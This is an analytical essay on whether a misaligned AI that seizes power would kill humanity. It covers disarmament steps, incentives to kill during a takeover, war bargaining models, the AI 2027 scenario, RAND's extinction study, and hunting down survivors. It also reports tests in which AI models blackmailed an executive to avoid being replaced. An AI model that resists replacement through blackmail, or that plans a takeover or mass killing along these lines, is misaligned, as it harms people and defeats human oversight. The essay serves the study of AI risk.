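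One participant in the discussion replied that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own metabolism. The guards could also run the settlement where people lived and maintain its machinery. The AI wouldn't have to invent anything new, since it would already have equally secure machines everywhere else.

With today's hardware, guarding a person could take far more energy than the person's metabolism uses. One of the best AI chips draws about 1,000 watts, ten times as much as a human body. If a guard needed ten chips, five guards per person would use 50 kilowatts, and guarding everyone would take about 410 trillion watts, over twenty times humanity's present energy use. An AI that had just seized power couldn't supply that, but an AI with a Dyson swarm would need only about a trillionth of the Sun's output. The hardware could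 also become much more efficient. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so five guards as efficient as brains would use about 100 watts, as much as the body of the person they guarded.

The participant's last point seems the strongest. An AI that spreads to other stars has to guard against rivals whether or not people are alive, because some of its own copies might drift towards different goals. A stray copy with its own factories could build a rival much more easily than people without computers could. The AI would therefore still need security if it killed everyone, and watching people would add little to that work.

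In his reply to Soares, Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance that humanity would seriously inconvenience it to much less than one in a billion.

An AI that waits a month to keep the Earth habitable gives up one part in 66 billion of what it could reach. If leaving people alive also gave it a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, its expected loss from that risk would be 66 times its loss from the delay. An AI with only a faint wish to spare people might therefore accept the delay but still kill them to be safe, unless the chance were closer to one in 66 billion. But trying to kill everyone is also risky, since people who learn of the attempt have nothing to lose by fighting.

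The danger to the AI would also shrink with time. One successful revolt could destroy it while all its computers are on Earth, but nothing people do on Earth could destroy it once it has copies around other stars. If it could guard people well enough to prevent a revolt for the first few decades, it would have much less reason to kill them later.

### What would the AI have to take away?

People can't build a superintelligence without specialized hardware. To train today's leading models, companies use tens of thousands of advanced chips or more, and as much electricity as a city. Only a few factories can make such chips, and they depend on machines that a single Dutch company builds. An AI could remove the particular threat Soares describes without killing anyone if it controlled those factories, collected the existing chips and erased the stored copies of other AI models.

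It might also want to remove other threats. The table starts with what people could most easily live without.

| What people have | What they could do with it | What losing it would do to them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and armed forces | Destroy data centres and power stations | Little direct harm, unless they fought to keep them |
| Advanced chips, chip factories and stored AI models | Build or run a rival AI | Severe economic damage, but few direct deaths |
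| Research laboratories | Develop new weapons | More deaths from disease, especially new diseases |
| Long-distance communications | Organise a revolt | Food and medicine stop reaching many cities |
| Power stations and heavy industry | Rebuild everything above | Most people in cities die |

An AI that was sure of its guards could stop after the second row of the table. A more cautious AI would go further, and by the last row, disarming people would have killed billions of them. The people who depend least on machines would again be most likely to survive.

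The AI might also kill or imprison the people it considered most dangerous, such as chip engineers, AI researchers, generals and popular leaders. A million such people would be about one in 8,000 of the world's population. Others could learn the same skills from books, but an engineer without a chip factory is hardly more dangerous to an AI than anyone else.

Five hundred people living on an island by fishing and gardening, with hand tools and a few solar panels, would need mines, steelworks, a chemical industry, a power grid and a chip factory before they could build a rival AI. Millions of specialists now do this work. Engineers built the first transistor in 1947, and getting from there to the chips that run today's AI took more than seventy years and the support of a world economy. It would help the islanders to know that it could be done, but they would have far too few people and lack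 most of the ores they needed. If they did make a start, their furnaces would be visible from space, and the AI could check one satellite picture a year and still have decades to respond.

If Soares is right, an AI has a strong reason to seize data centres, a weaker reason to ruin cities and almost no reason to attack the island. This reasoning leads to extinction only if the AI thinks that removing a risk already close to zero is worth the effort of hunting people down. An AI that cared only about its own resources might think so if the hunt used very few of them, but even a very slight reason to keep people alive would probably stop it.

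### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

All of this assumes the AI has already won. An AI still fighting for power has much more to gain from killing people.

Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over without killing many people and a 70% chance if it kills billions. Mass killing then increases the resources it can expect to control by 40%. An AI that would give up only a thousandth of those resources to spare people would still kill them. Suppose instead that a much stronger AI would succeed 999,999 times in a million without killing many people. Killing them would increase its expected resources by at most about a millionth, so the same small concern for people would be enough to stop it.

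For this reason, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, doesn't expect slight kindness to help much during a takeover, although he thinks it could save most people from the industrial expansion afterwards. The AI might need to make human survival one of its top priorities to greatly reduce deaths during the takeover. He adds that if the AI had won most of the power but people still posed a slight threat, it might exterminate most of them to improve its chances of staying in control.

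The relationship doesn't hold for the weakest systems. An AI that can't kill many people, or that its owners would quickly shut down if it tried, has good reason to behave well. The most dangerous AI is probably one that is strong enough to cause a catastrophe but too weak to win reliably without one.

A resource-seeking AI might kill some people to make others give in, since it might have to carry out one threat before people believed the next. But it would need survivors who could surrender, so coercion would give it no reason to kill everyone. If it started a war or a pandemic to weaken human governments, far more people could die, because it might not be able to control how far either one spread. Even so, it would only need to kill enough people to stop governments from resisting, and a scattered population with no working state could not organise much of a defence.

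An AI could also kill many people and still lose. Another participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks the first AI that tries to eradicate humanity may well be unable to do it. Several attempts could fail before one succeeded. If each of ten rogue AIs had a 10% chance of being in a position where mass killing would help it, the chance that at least one was in that position would be about 65%. Survivors of a failed attempt would be better prepared for the next AI, which might then give up the idea or decide that it had to be more ruthless.

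War between rival AIs is dangerous for a similar reason, and Christiano groups it with the case of the weak AI. In both, the AI faces an opponent who could beat it, so it can spare few resources for anything except winning. People who sided with one AI would also become targets for the other. Peace between the AIs would end this danger but might not help people much. One participant in the discussion suggests that the AIs could agree to split the universe and forget to include humanity in the negotiations.

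### How many people die when power changes hands?

Most coups kill only a tiny fraction of the country's people. In Portugal in April 1974, army officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted more than forty years, and only a handful of people died. Plotters usually seize a few buildings and arrest a few leaders, and the rest of the country obeys whoever seems to have won. An AI that gained control of governments and armies in a similar way might not need to kill many people either.

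Some seizures of power kill far more people. In Indonesia in 1965, a group of officers kidnapped and killed six generals in a failed coup. The army blamed the Communist Party, and over the following months soldiers and civilian militias killed at least half a million people, about one in 200 Indonesians. The army wanted to destroy an organisation that could have competed with it for power. An AI might do the same to any organisation that could resist it, and leave most other people alone.

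Comparing an AI takeover to a coup is probably too optimistic. Officers who seize a country want its people to keep working and paying taxes, and many have relatives on the other side. An AI has no relatives among us, and it may need our work only for a while. If the takeover isn't quick, a world war may be a closer comparison. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, which would be roughly 250 million people today.

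Greenblatt's guess is much higher than either comparison suggests. Leaving aside the cases in which industrial expansion kills everyone, he expects the takeover to kill around 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Extinction accounts for only 5 of those 25 percentage points, and the rest comes from cases in which some people survive the takeover, though possibly only a minority.

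### When would the two sides make a deal?

War is wasteful, so two sides that understand what they are risking can usually find a deal that is better for both. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard political science model of this to AIs whose goals conflict with ours and who have about as much power as we do.

In the model, two sides compete for a pot of resources. If they fight, the winner takes the pot, but the war destroys a fraction d of it. If the AI's chance of winning is p, each side can expect this from a war:

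AI: p × (1 − d)

People: (1 − p) × (1 − d)

Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war against people, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake. The AI can then expect to get 48% of the original resources by fighting, and people can expect 32%. Avoiding war would preserve the other 20% for them to share. Any deal that gives the AI between 48% and 68% is therefore better for both sides than war.

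Such deals fail when the two sides disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 80%, it will want at least 64% of the pot. If people put theirs at 70%, they will want at least 56%. The two demands add up to 120%, so no deal can satisfy both.

Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind. No human army has ever fought an AI, so there are no earlier wars of this type to study. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. Biological and chemical weapons might have no effect on it. Each side might also bluff, and people who think of AIs as docile tools may feel certain of victory and see no reason to bargain.

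A deal can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Suppose people have a 70% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance next year. They can expect 56% of the pot from fighting now. If they wait, the AI will be able to get 72% by fighting, so it will never have to offer them more than 28%. It could promise them more, but nothing would force it to do so. People therefore do better by attacking now, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of an attack meant to prevent such a shift in power.

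He thinks AIs could cause unusually large and sudden shifts, because they may gain new abilities abruptly and may help improve themselves. Compromise over an off switch or an AI's right to improve itself is also hard, because whichever side gets its way becomes stronger in the next dispute.

Goldstein's third cause could make a war deadlier once it had started. Human enemies sometimes limit a war without a formal agreement by observing boundaries that both can recognise, such as a coastline or the general refusal to use nuclear weapons. Each side usually has cities and civilians that it wants the other to spare. An AI may have neither, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return. In Goldstein's numerical example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side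 benefits from holding back only if the other is more likely than not to hold back too, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Goldstein leaves out AIs that are vastly stronger than people, because they would lose almost nothing in a war. He compares this to people stepping on anthills. By the same arithmetic, people could demand very little from such an AI. If it would win 999 times in 1,000 and the war would destroy only a thousandth of the resources at stake, it would never need to offer people more than about 0.2% of them.

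That would still be far more than people need to survive. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeat is a much bigger loss to the AI than a month's delay, so it would gain by accepting a surrender that left everyone alive and disarmed. But people would have to give up their weapons first and then trust the AI not to kill them. If they refused, the AI might have to fight a war that both sides would rather avoid.

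### Would today's models harm someone who threatens them?

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested AI models in a position a little like that of a weak AI whose owners plan to replace it. In the main experiment, each model had instructions to serve American interests. It learned from the fictional company's emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook and would replace it later that day with one with the opposite goals. It also learned that Kyle, the executive behind the change, was having an affair.

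The researchers then tried to make blackmail look like the only way for the model to protect its goal. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. GPT-4o did so in only 15% of runs and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed him until the researchers added a little to its instructions, after which it did so in 12% of runs.

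These rates are for blackmail, not for the even more artificial test in which most of the models were willing to let the trapped executive die.

The comparisons between different versions of the experiment are more informative than the headline rates. The threat of replacement alone, or the conflict over goals alone, was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. When the researchers removed both, they saw none. When the models had ethical ways to reach their goals, they generally chose them. This fits the argument that an AI with few options is more likely to do harm. The experiment isn't evidence that an AI would go on to attack people who weren't in its way, because the models had a reason to act against only one man.

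It is hard to tell whether the models treated the situation as real. Claude misbehaved less when it wrote that it was in a test and more when it wrote that the situation was real, so the tests could understate how much it would misbehave in real use. They could also overstate it, because a model may act out the story it seems to be in when every email points towards blackmail. At the time, Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved this way.

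Later models do much better on the blackmail test. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says that its Claude models, beginning with Claude Haiku 4.5, no longer blackmail people in it. Part of the improvement may be specific to the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar artificial scenarios, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from its training. The researchers got the same improvement with a much smaller set of examples in which the AI itself wasn't facing the dilemma, and they think this kind of training is more likely to carry over to new situations.

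The newest models still fail in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. These failures are much less serious than letting a man suffocate, but they mean developers can't yet use a good result on the blackmail test to predict how a model will behave when it meets a different kind of obstacle.

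## Would it need people to keep its machines running?

An AI that killed people to protect itself might not outlive them for long, because people supply the electricity and spare parts that its computers need. The research group AI Impacts makes this argument in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI). The post responds to Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody dropping dead in the same second. It argues that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself.

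Without operators, fuel deliveries and repair crews, the electricity would fail first. Most large grids would probably go down within days. Data centres have diesel generators, but usually only enough fuel on site for a day or two. Some dams and solar farms might run longer, until a part broke and nobody was there to replace it.

Chips wear out too. AI Impacts puts the working life of the GPUs that run most AI systems at about five to seven years. To replace them, an AI would need one of the most complicated supply chains people have ever built. Only a few companies, spread around the world, can do each step, and much of what they know is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the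 machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could easily need decades to restart the factories.

### Could it prepare in advance?

AI Impacts accepts that a superintelligence might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but says it would have to try each skill in practice before relying on it, or risk its future on work it had never done. Robots with good hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have hands that could do almost any trade but still have to learn it.

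The AI could practise running its machines without people before it killed anyone. AI Impacts replies that this would be much easier to detect than a lie about the AI's goals, since a chip factory is hard to hide. But people might not see anything wrong with it. In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, Ajeya Cotra of the AI testing organisation METR expects AI companies and chip factories to race to automate their own work as soon as AIs can do all of it, because that would be faster and cheaper. If she is right, companies would do this practice for the AI while trying to save money. After a takeover, the AI could also practise openly.

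The AI could also persuade or force the workers it needs to keep working until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the AI would need all of them, across many countries, and not just a small group it had chosen. This seems to be the weakest of AI Impacts' answers. Power station technicians already work for a wage, and an AI that controlled governments and companies could keep paying them without having to persuade them of anything. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could hold power securely while still depending on people for important physical work.

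Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts says its argument applies to an AI with long-term goals, which it can't pursue once its computers stop. An AI without such goals has less reason to seek power, though it might still kill everyone and itself.

An AI that did want to survive could make the same mistake by accident. Suppose the chip supply chain includes 20 people whom nobody could replace. If an AI released a pandemic that killed one person in ten at random, the chance that all 20 survived would be only about 12%. Companies train stand-ins, so the real chain is probably sturdier, but an AI might not find out how sturdy until after it had released the pandemic.

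### How the problem looks to the AI

A commenter under the AI Impacts post complained that it was written with no effort to "think from the AI's perspective", so it misses obvious partial solutions and overstates the difficulties. The commenter agreed that an AI would need the Earth to stay habitable for people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many days.

An AI could make its chips last longer by running a tenth of them at a time and storing the rest. If each chip worked for six years, the stock might last about 60 years, provided the stored chips didn't decay. The AI could power them from solar panels and batteries beside the data centre instead of the grid. Cotra suggests that AIs might at first shrink themselves so that more copies fit on the same hardware. But the AI would still need robots to replace failed parts, and eventually factories to make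 new parts. If it killed everyone before it had enough robots, it would have a few decades at best to build an industry with whatever machines still worked.

A patient AI would have little reason to kill everyone while its machines might still need people. By Ord's figures, an AI that waited ten years to expand into space would lose about one part in 550 million of what it could reach. If killing everyone now brought even a 1% chance that its machines would break down for good, its expected loss would be about 5.5 million times larger than the loss from waiting. With today's robots, the chance would be far higher than 1%.

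But people might endanger the AI while it waited. If it saw a 2% chance that they would overthrow it during those ten years and a 1% chance that its machines would fail without them, it would be safer to kill them at once. An AI is therefore most likely to wait if it is firmly in control or knows that it can't yet keep its machines running without people.

### Which people would it need?

Only part of the supply chain has good employment figures. The International Energy Agency's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025) counted 76 million energy workers in 2024. That is too many for this purpose, because it includes people who make vehicles or improve the energy efficiency of buildings. According to Power Peak Digest, a trade publication, 22.6 million people work in the generation, transmission, distribution and storage of electricity. Data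 centres use roughly 2% of the world's electricity, and 2% of those workers would be about 450,000 people. But a grid would need most of its staff even if it supplied only data centres, so the AI would need more than 450,000 workers.

The AI would also need miners, chemical workers, lorry drivers, machine builders and chip engineers. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count them.

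Fifty million workers would be about 0.6% of humanity. If each of them needed nine other people to provide food, housing and medical care and raise children, the total would be 500 million, or about 6%. On these assumptions, an AI could kill more than 90% of people and still keep its machines running.

An AI would find it hard to kill everyone except the workers it needed. A pandemic wouldn't spare engineers unless the AI vaccinated them first, and people whose parents and friends had just died might sabotage the machines instead of repairing them. An AI that needed careful work from 50 million people would therefore have good reason to leave many more than that alive. Still, its need for skilled workers would protect a pensioner or a subsistence farmer much less than it would protect a turbine engineer.

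The people an AI needed most would often live in large cities, where shortages would kill people soonest. An AI that diverted electricity and fuel to its own construction projects would therefore have to keep supplying the cities where its workers lived.

The AI might even want more workers as its industry grew. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers an economy in which machines can do 19 of every 20 tasks. People who lost their jobs could all move to the remaining tasks, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. An AI that had killed most people would run short much sooner. But with output doubling every year, the economy would reach the twentyfold limit in a little over four years, and Binder expects machines would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then.

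People's physical labour may protect them for longer than their knowledge does. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could happen a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. During that time, the AI would still need people for physical work such as climbing poles and crawling under floors, even though it no longer needed engineers' knowledge.

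Cotra thinks it plausible that only thousands of these workers would be needed, because millions of robots would do the rest. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, since the awkward jobs are scattered around the world. If a machine breaks in a Chilean mine, someone has to be there to fix it. The difference matters because an AI could recruit or coerce thousands of people much more easily than tens of millions.

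### When would it stop needing them?

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. It would need robots and factories as well as intelligence, because it would have to repair its power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build new data centres. In January 2026 she wrote that such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks it has a 10 or 20% chance of never existing.

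In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that AIs could cross on the way to replacing people in any industry. The table applies them to the production of AI itself, including power stations and chip factories.

| Threshold | What would happen to production if all the people disappeared |
|---|---|
| None yet | It would stop |
| Adequacy | It would fall catastrophically but continue |
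| Parity | It would fall, but by less than if all the AIs disappeared |
| Supremacy | It would rise |

Once an AI reaches adequacy, it could survive killing everyone, but it would grow more slowly without people's help. People remain useful to it until supremacy, when they no longer add anything, like a human helping a chess computer choose its moves. A patient AI would lose little by waiting until then, so its need for people might protect them for most of this period, as long as it didn't see them as a threat.

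Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than hardware does, so better AI would make them much more useful. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too, especially the hands and how often the robots need repair. Six years ago, he visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not a common sight in most places.

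Binder sides with Cotra. He notes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s. Such machines can already do skilled work when a person controls them, so an AI that could do any remote job should be able to control them too. He adds that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, so companies would have a strong incentive to build such robots even if no AI encouraged them to.

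However, the number of working robots also depends on how long each one lasts. Suppose factories make 10 million robots a year. If each one lasts five years, 50 million will be working at any time. If each lasts only a week and nobody can repair it, fewer than 200,000 will be working. The repair problem Lee raises could therefore delay self-sufficiency by years, even if every robot had excellent hands and a superhuman mind.

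Factories are far from making 10 million humanoid robots a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's present supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Epoch thinks factories could plausibly make 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. That estimate assumes ordinary human managers and leaves out robots that build other robots. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, but he thinks the first generation of machines would take several years to build. Even if an AI capable of running everything appeared tomorrow, it would probably need human workers for some years.

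### An AI that waits

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional story about an AI that waits until it has its own robots before it kills anyone. The story was extrapolated from existing trends and informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* warns that its forecast becomes much less certain after 2026, and it includes a second ending in which humans stay in control.

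In the first ending, an AI called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it holds back because people could probably still switch it off. During 2028 it persuades the United States to build special economic zones full of new factories, while a Chinese AI does the same in China. High wages attract workers who have lost their jobs, and Agent-5 directs them in detail through phones and smart glasses. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs merge, and by then only a few niche industries still have anything useful to sell to the robot economy.

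The merged AI keeps waiting because more power makes it more certain to succeed. In 2030 it fills the zones and builds around human settlements for about three months, until people are too much in the way. Then it uses biological weapons to kill nearly everyone and drones to kill the survivors. AI 2027's own short summary says that the AI releases the weapon once people have built enough robots. The AI's need for human labour therefore keeps people alive for about two and a half years after it could first have attempted a coup.

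The story shows how an AI could get through the period when it depends on people without forcing anyone to work. It isn't evidence that the AI would have to kill them afterwards, because the story assumes an AI with practically no concern for what people want. Its pace is also very fast. If the million robots a month were humanoids, production at the end of 2028 would be 750 times the 2025 rate, which is more than Epoch AI thinks plausible even for two years later. A superintelligent manager might explain some of the difference.

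When the story came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI that can match people at most work, but their median dates were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, gives the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research in a July 2026 podcast from 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That is more than a year later than in the story. According to the podcast's host, Rodriguez, he thinks superintelligent AIs would then create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. If so, the AIs would soon not need even the most useful workers. If Lee's median is right instead, an AI that took power in 2030 would still need human workers in the 2070s, most of whom haven't been born yet.

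## How hard would it be to kill the last survivors?

*AI 2027* only briefly mentions the people who survive its AI's first attack. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American research institute RAND, examines that stage more closely. The three researchers tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They expected humans to be too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered to wipe out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

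### Three ways to try

A RAND team studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or a deliberately altered climate. For nuclear war, it found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a war using every existing warhead would probably leave some people alive because they live so far apart.

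The team was less sure about disease, which they couldn't rule out as a cause of extinction, though they couldn't determine whether it was a likely one. Vermeer thinks the main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they heard of the danger, because an AI would have to reach each of them separately.

The climate case came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer thinks people could survive ordinary global warming, by moving to the poles if necessary, but that someone who deliberately heated the planet could leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat but was unsure what an AI would add, since people could do the same without one.

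They concluded that in all three cases the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that do the damage, persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and didn't notice its plan, and keep running without human maintainers. It would need to run without people because it would still have survivors to find after society had collapsed.

The team added that several methods together might succeed even if each would fail alone. A group large enough to recover might also die out in the next natural disaster, because it would be much weaker than today's societies.

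An AI needs to persuade and deceive people only if it hasn't yet won. Once it holds all the power, it has no inspectors to hide from. A deliberate aim is also not always necessary. The team concluded that nobody would cause extinction in these three ways without intending to, which is reasonable because each is a form of attack. But the three don't include the growth of an AI's own industry, whose waste heat could make the Earth unlivable even if the AI had no wish to harm anyone.

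The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, criticised the study for leaving out the step before extinction, in which an AI takes control. An AI doesn't have to kill everyone, or even very many people, to do that. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. The group also objected that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of.

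One reader replied that RAND had deliberately studied only extinction, and that a critic should first name a method the team had missed. Nobody can list everything a superintelligence might invent, so the study can't rule out extinction. But the possibility of an unknown invention isn't enough to estimate how likely extinction is.

### How many people are enough?

A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

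| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8.2 billion | Survivors in a city of ten million, if deaths are random |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 10 |

The right-hand column matters because survivors have to find one another. The 8,200 people left in the bottom row are strangers spread over six continents, and many would never meet another survivor. The same number of people on a few islands would have families, boats and gardens, and their low numbers might hardly affect them.

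A minimum viable population is the smallest population that is likely to last. A 2007 survey by Traill, Bradshaw and Brook, cited in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), found a median estimate of about 5,000 across many species. For humans, some of the most detailed work comes from people who design imaginary starships. The crews would live and die on the way to another star, so no newcomers could join them.

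Estimates of the smallest workable crew for a multi-generational space voyage range from 98 to 44,000 people. The lowest, presented as a lower limit, is from *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri* (2018), a simulation in which strict rules about who has children with whom keep inbreeding to a minimum. The anthropologist John Moore had earlier estimated 150 to 180 people, using a model that tracked the ages and sexes of a group. According to *World ships* (2020), he originally wanted the model to study how prehistoric people spread across the globe.

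The highest estimate, 14,000 to 44,000, is from another anthropologist, Cameron Smith. He wanted to preserve as much genetic diversity as possible, and he allowed for harmful mutations and a catastrophe on the way. *HERITAGE* (2017) simulated a crew modelled on his proposal and supports his allowance for a catastrophe, since a severe disaster did not endanger the mission with the larger crew. Inbreeding in that crew settled at about 6% on average, roughly the level in children of first cousins.

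Survivors on Earth wouldn't follow a breeding plan, so they would need more than 98 people. But Smith's figure is for a crew that can never meet outsiders and has to arrive in good genetic health. People can live with more inbreeding than that standard allows, and isolated groups on Earth might find each other after a few generations.

At least one real population grew from a very small group. In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific with six men and about a dozen women from Polynesia. Within eleven years all but one of the men were dead, most of them by violence, but by 1856 the island had more than 190 inhabitants. Ships began visiting in 1808, so the islanders weren't completely cut off. Still, the example makes Vermeer's figure of a few thousand look cautious if the survivors live together and can feed themselves.

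### Islands, forests and submarines

Isolation has saved people from epidemics before. In 1918, influenza killed about a fifth of the population of Western Samoa, while nearby American Samoa kept infected ships out and recorded no deaths. But nobody was trying to get the virus past that quarantine, as an AI that wanted to kill everyone might.

People who already live by fishing, herding or gardening in remote places have a much better chance of surviving in the long run than people in some refuges that sound safer. Roughly a thousand people spend the winter at research stations in Antarctica, but ships and aircraft bring their food. A nuclear submarine makes its own oxygen and fresh water but carries food for only about three months, after which the crew has to find land where something still grows.

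Such people were central to the most systematic attempt to forecast extinction, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics, estimated various risks to humanity. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament defined "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

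Many of the forecasters thought this would be extremely hard to bring about. They pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that peoples who have no contact with the outside world number about ten thousand, twice the tournament's threshold. One team wrote that a single tribe that fully isolated itself could keep humanity going through the worst possible disease. Their median estimates for AI by 2100 were:

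| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that the superforecasters put the chance of near-extinction, given an AI catastrophe, at a little over a sixth, and the experts put it at a quarter. Both groups therefore thought most AI catastrophes would leave more than 5,000 survivors.

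The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but they rated AI about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be because an AI can deliberately hunt down survivors, which a nuclear winter can't.

The figures for AI are low partly because forecasters doubted that very capable AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AI could replace all human labour by 2070, more than four times the figure the same people had given without that assumption. Their forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and many of them might give higher figures now.

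More discussion might not have settled the disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. History can't settle it either. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a University of Cambridge review, every route to extinction would need events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened.

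### Would the AI bother?

Some forecasters doubted that even a paperclip maximiser would search every jungle village for people. One team compared the villagers to raccoons, which humans don't try to exterminate because raccoons are hardly a threat.

When humans try to eradicate something, the last cases take the most work. A vaccination campaign cut the world's polio cases by more than 99% between 1988 and 2000. In 2025, wild poliovirus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the campaign was spending roughly a billion dollars a year.

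The effort required rises in the same way in a simple model of a search. Suppose ten thousand communities survive, and each month the AI's machines find half of those they haven't yet found. In the first month they find 5,000. After a little over a year only one is left, and it takes them another six weeks, on average, to find it. The last community therefore takes about 7,000 times as much searching as each of the first 5,000. If its members know that machines are looking for them, finding them may take much longer. The Japanese soldier Hiroo Onoda hid on a small Philippine island for 29 years after the Second World War, although several search parties went to look for him.

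Meanwhile, the AI would gain less from each new death, because the last survivors, such as families who fish with nets, would hardly be a danger to it. Their land might be useful, but the AI could take it without looking for anyone who had fled.

All this makes the hunt look like a waste of effort, but an AI with a very large industry would hardly notice the effort. Suppose the whole search takes fourteen months and uses a millionth of the AI's industry. That sets its expansion back by about 37 seconds. By Ord's figures, a year's delay loses it about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the resources it could reach, so the hunt loses it:

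37 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ years

1.2 × 10⁻⁶ × 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁶

An indifferent AI would therefore gain by hunting down the survivors if it saw more than about a one in five quadrillion chance that they would ever ruin its plans. It would have to be extraordinarily confident to put the chance lower than that. Killing them would take a negligible share of its resources, whereas people leave raccoons alone because exterminating them would take money and time that people want for other things.

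However, even a faint wish to spare people would keep the AI from hunting down the survivors. If it saw a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of losing everything to them, but would give up a trillionth of its resources to spare them, the wish would outweigh the danger a thousand times over. So once an AI's industry is large, the fate of the last survivors depends much more on whether it wishes to spare them at all than on how well they hide.

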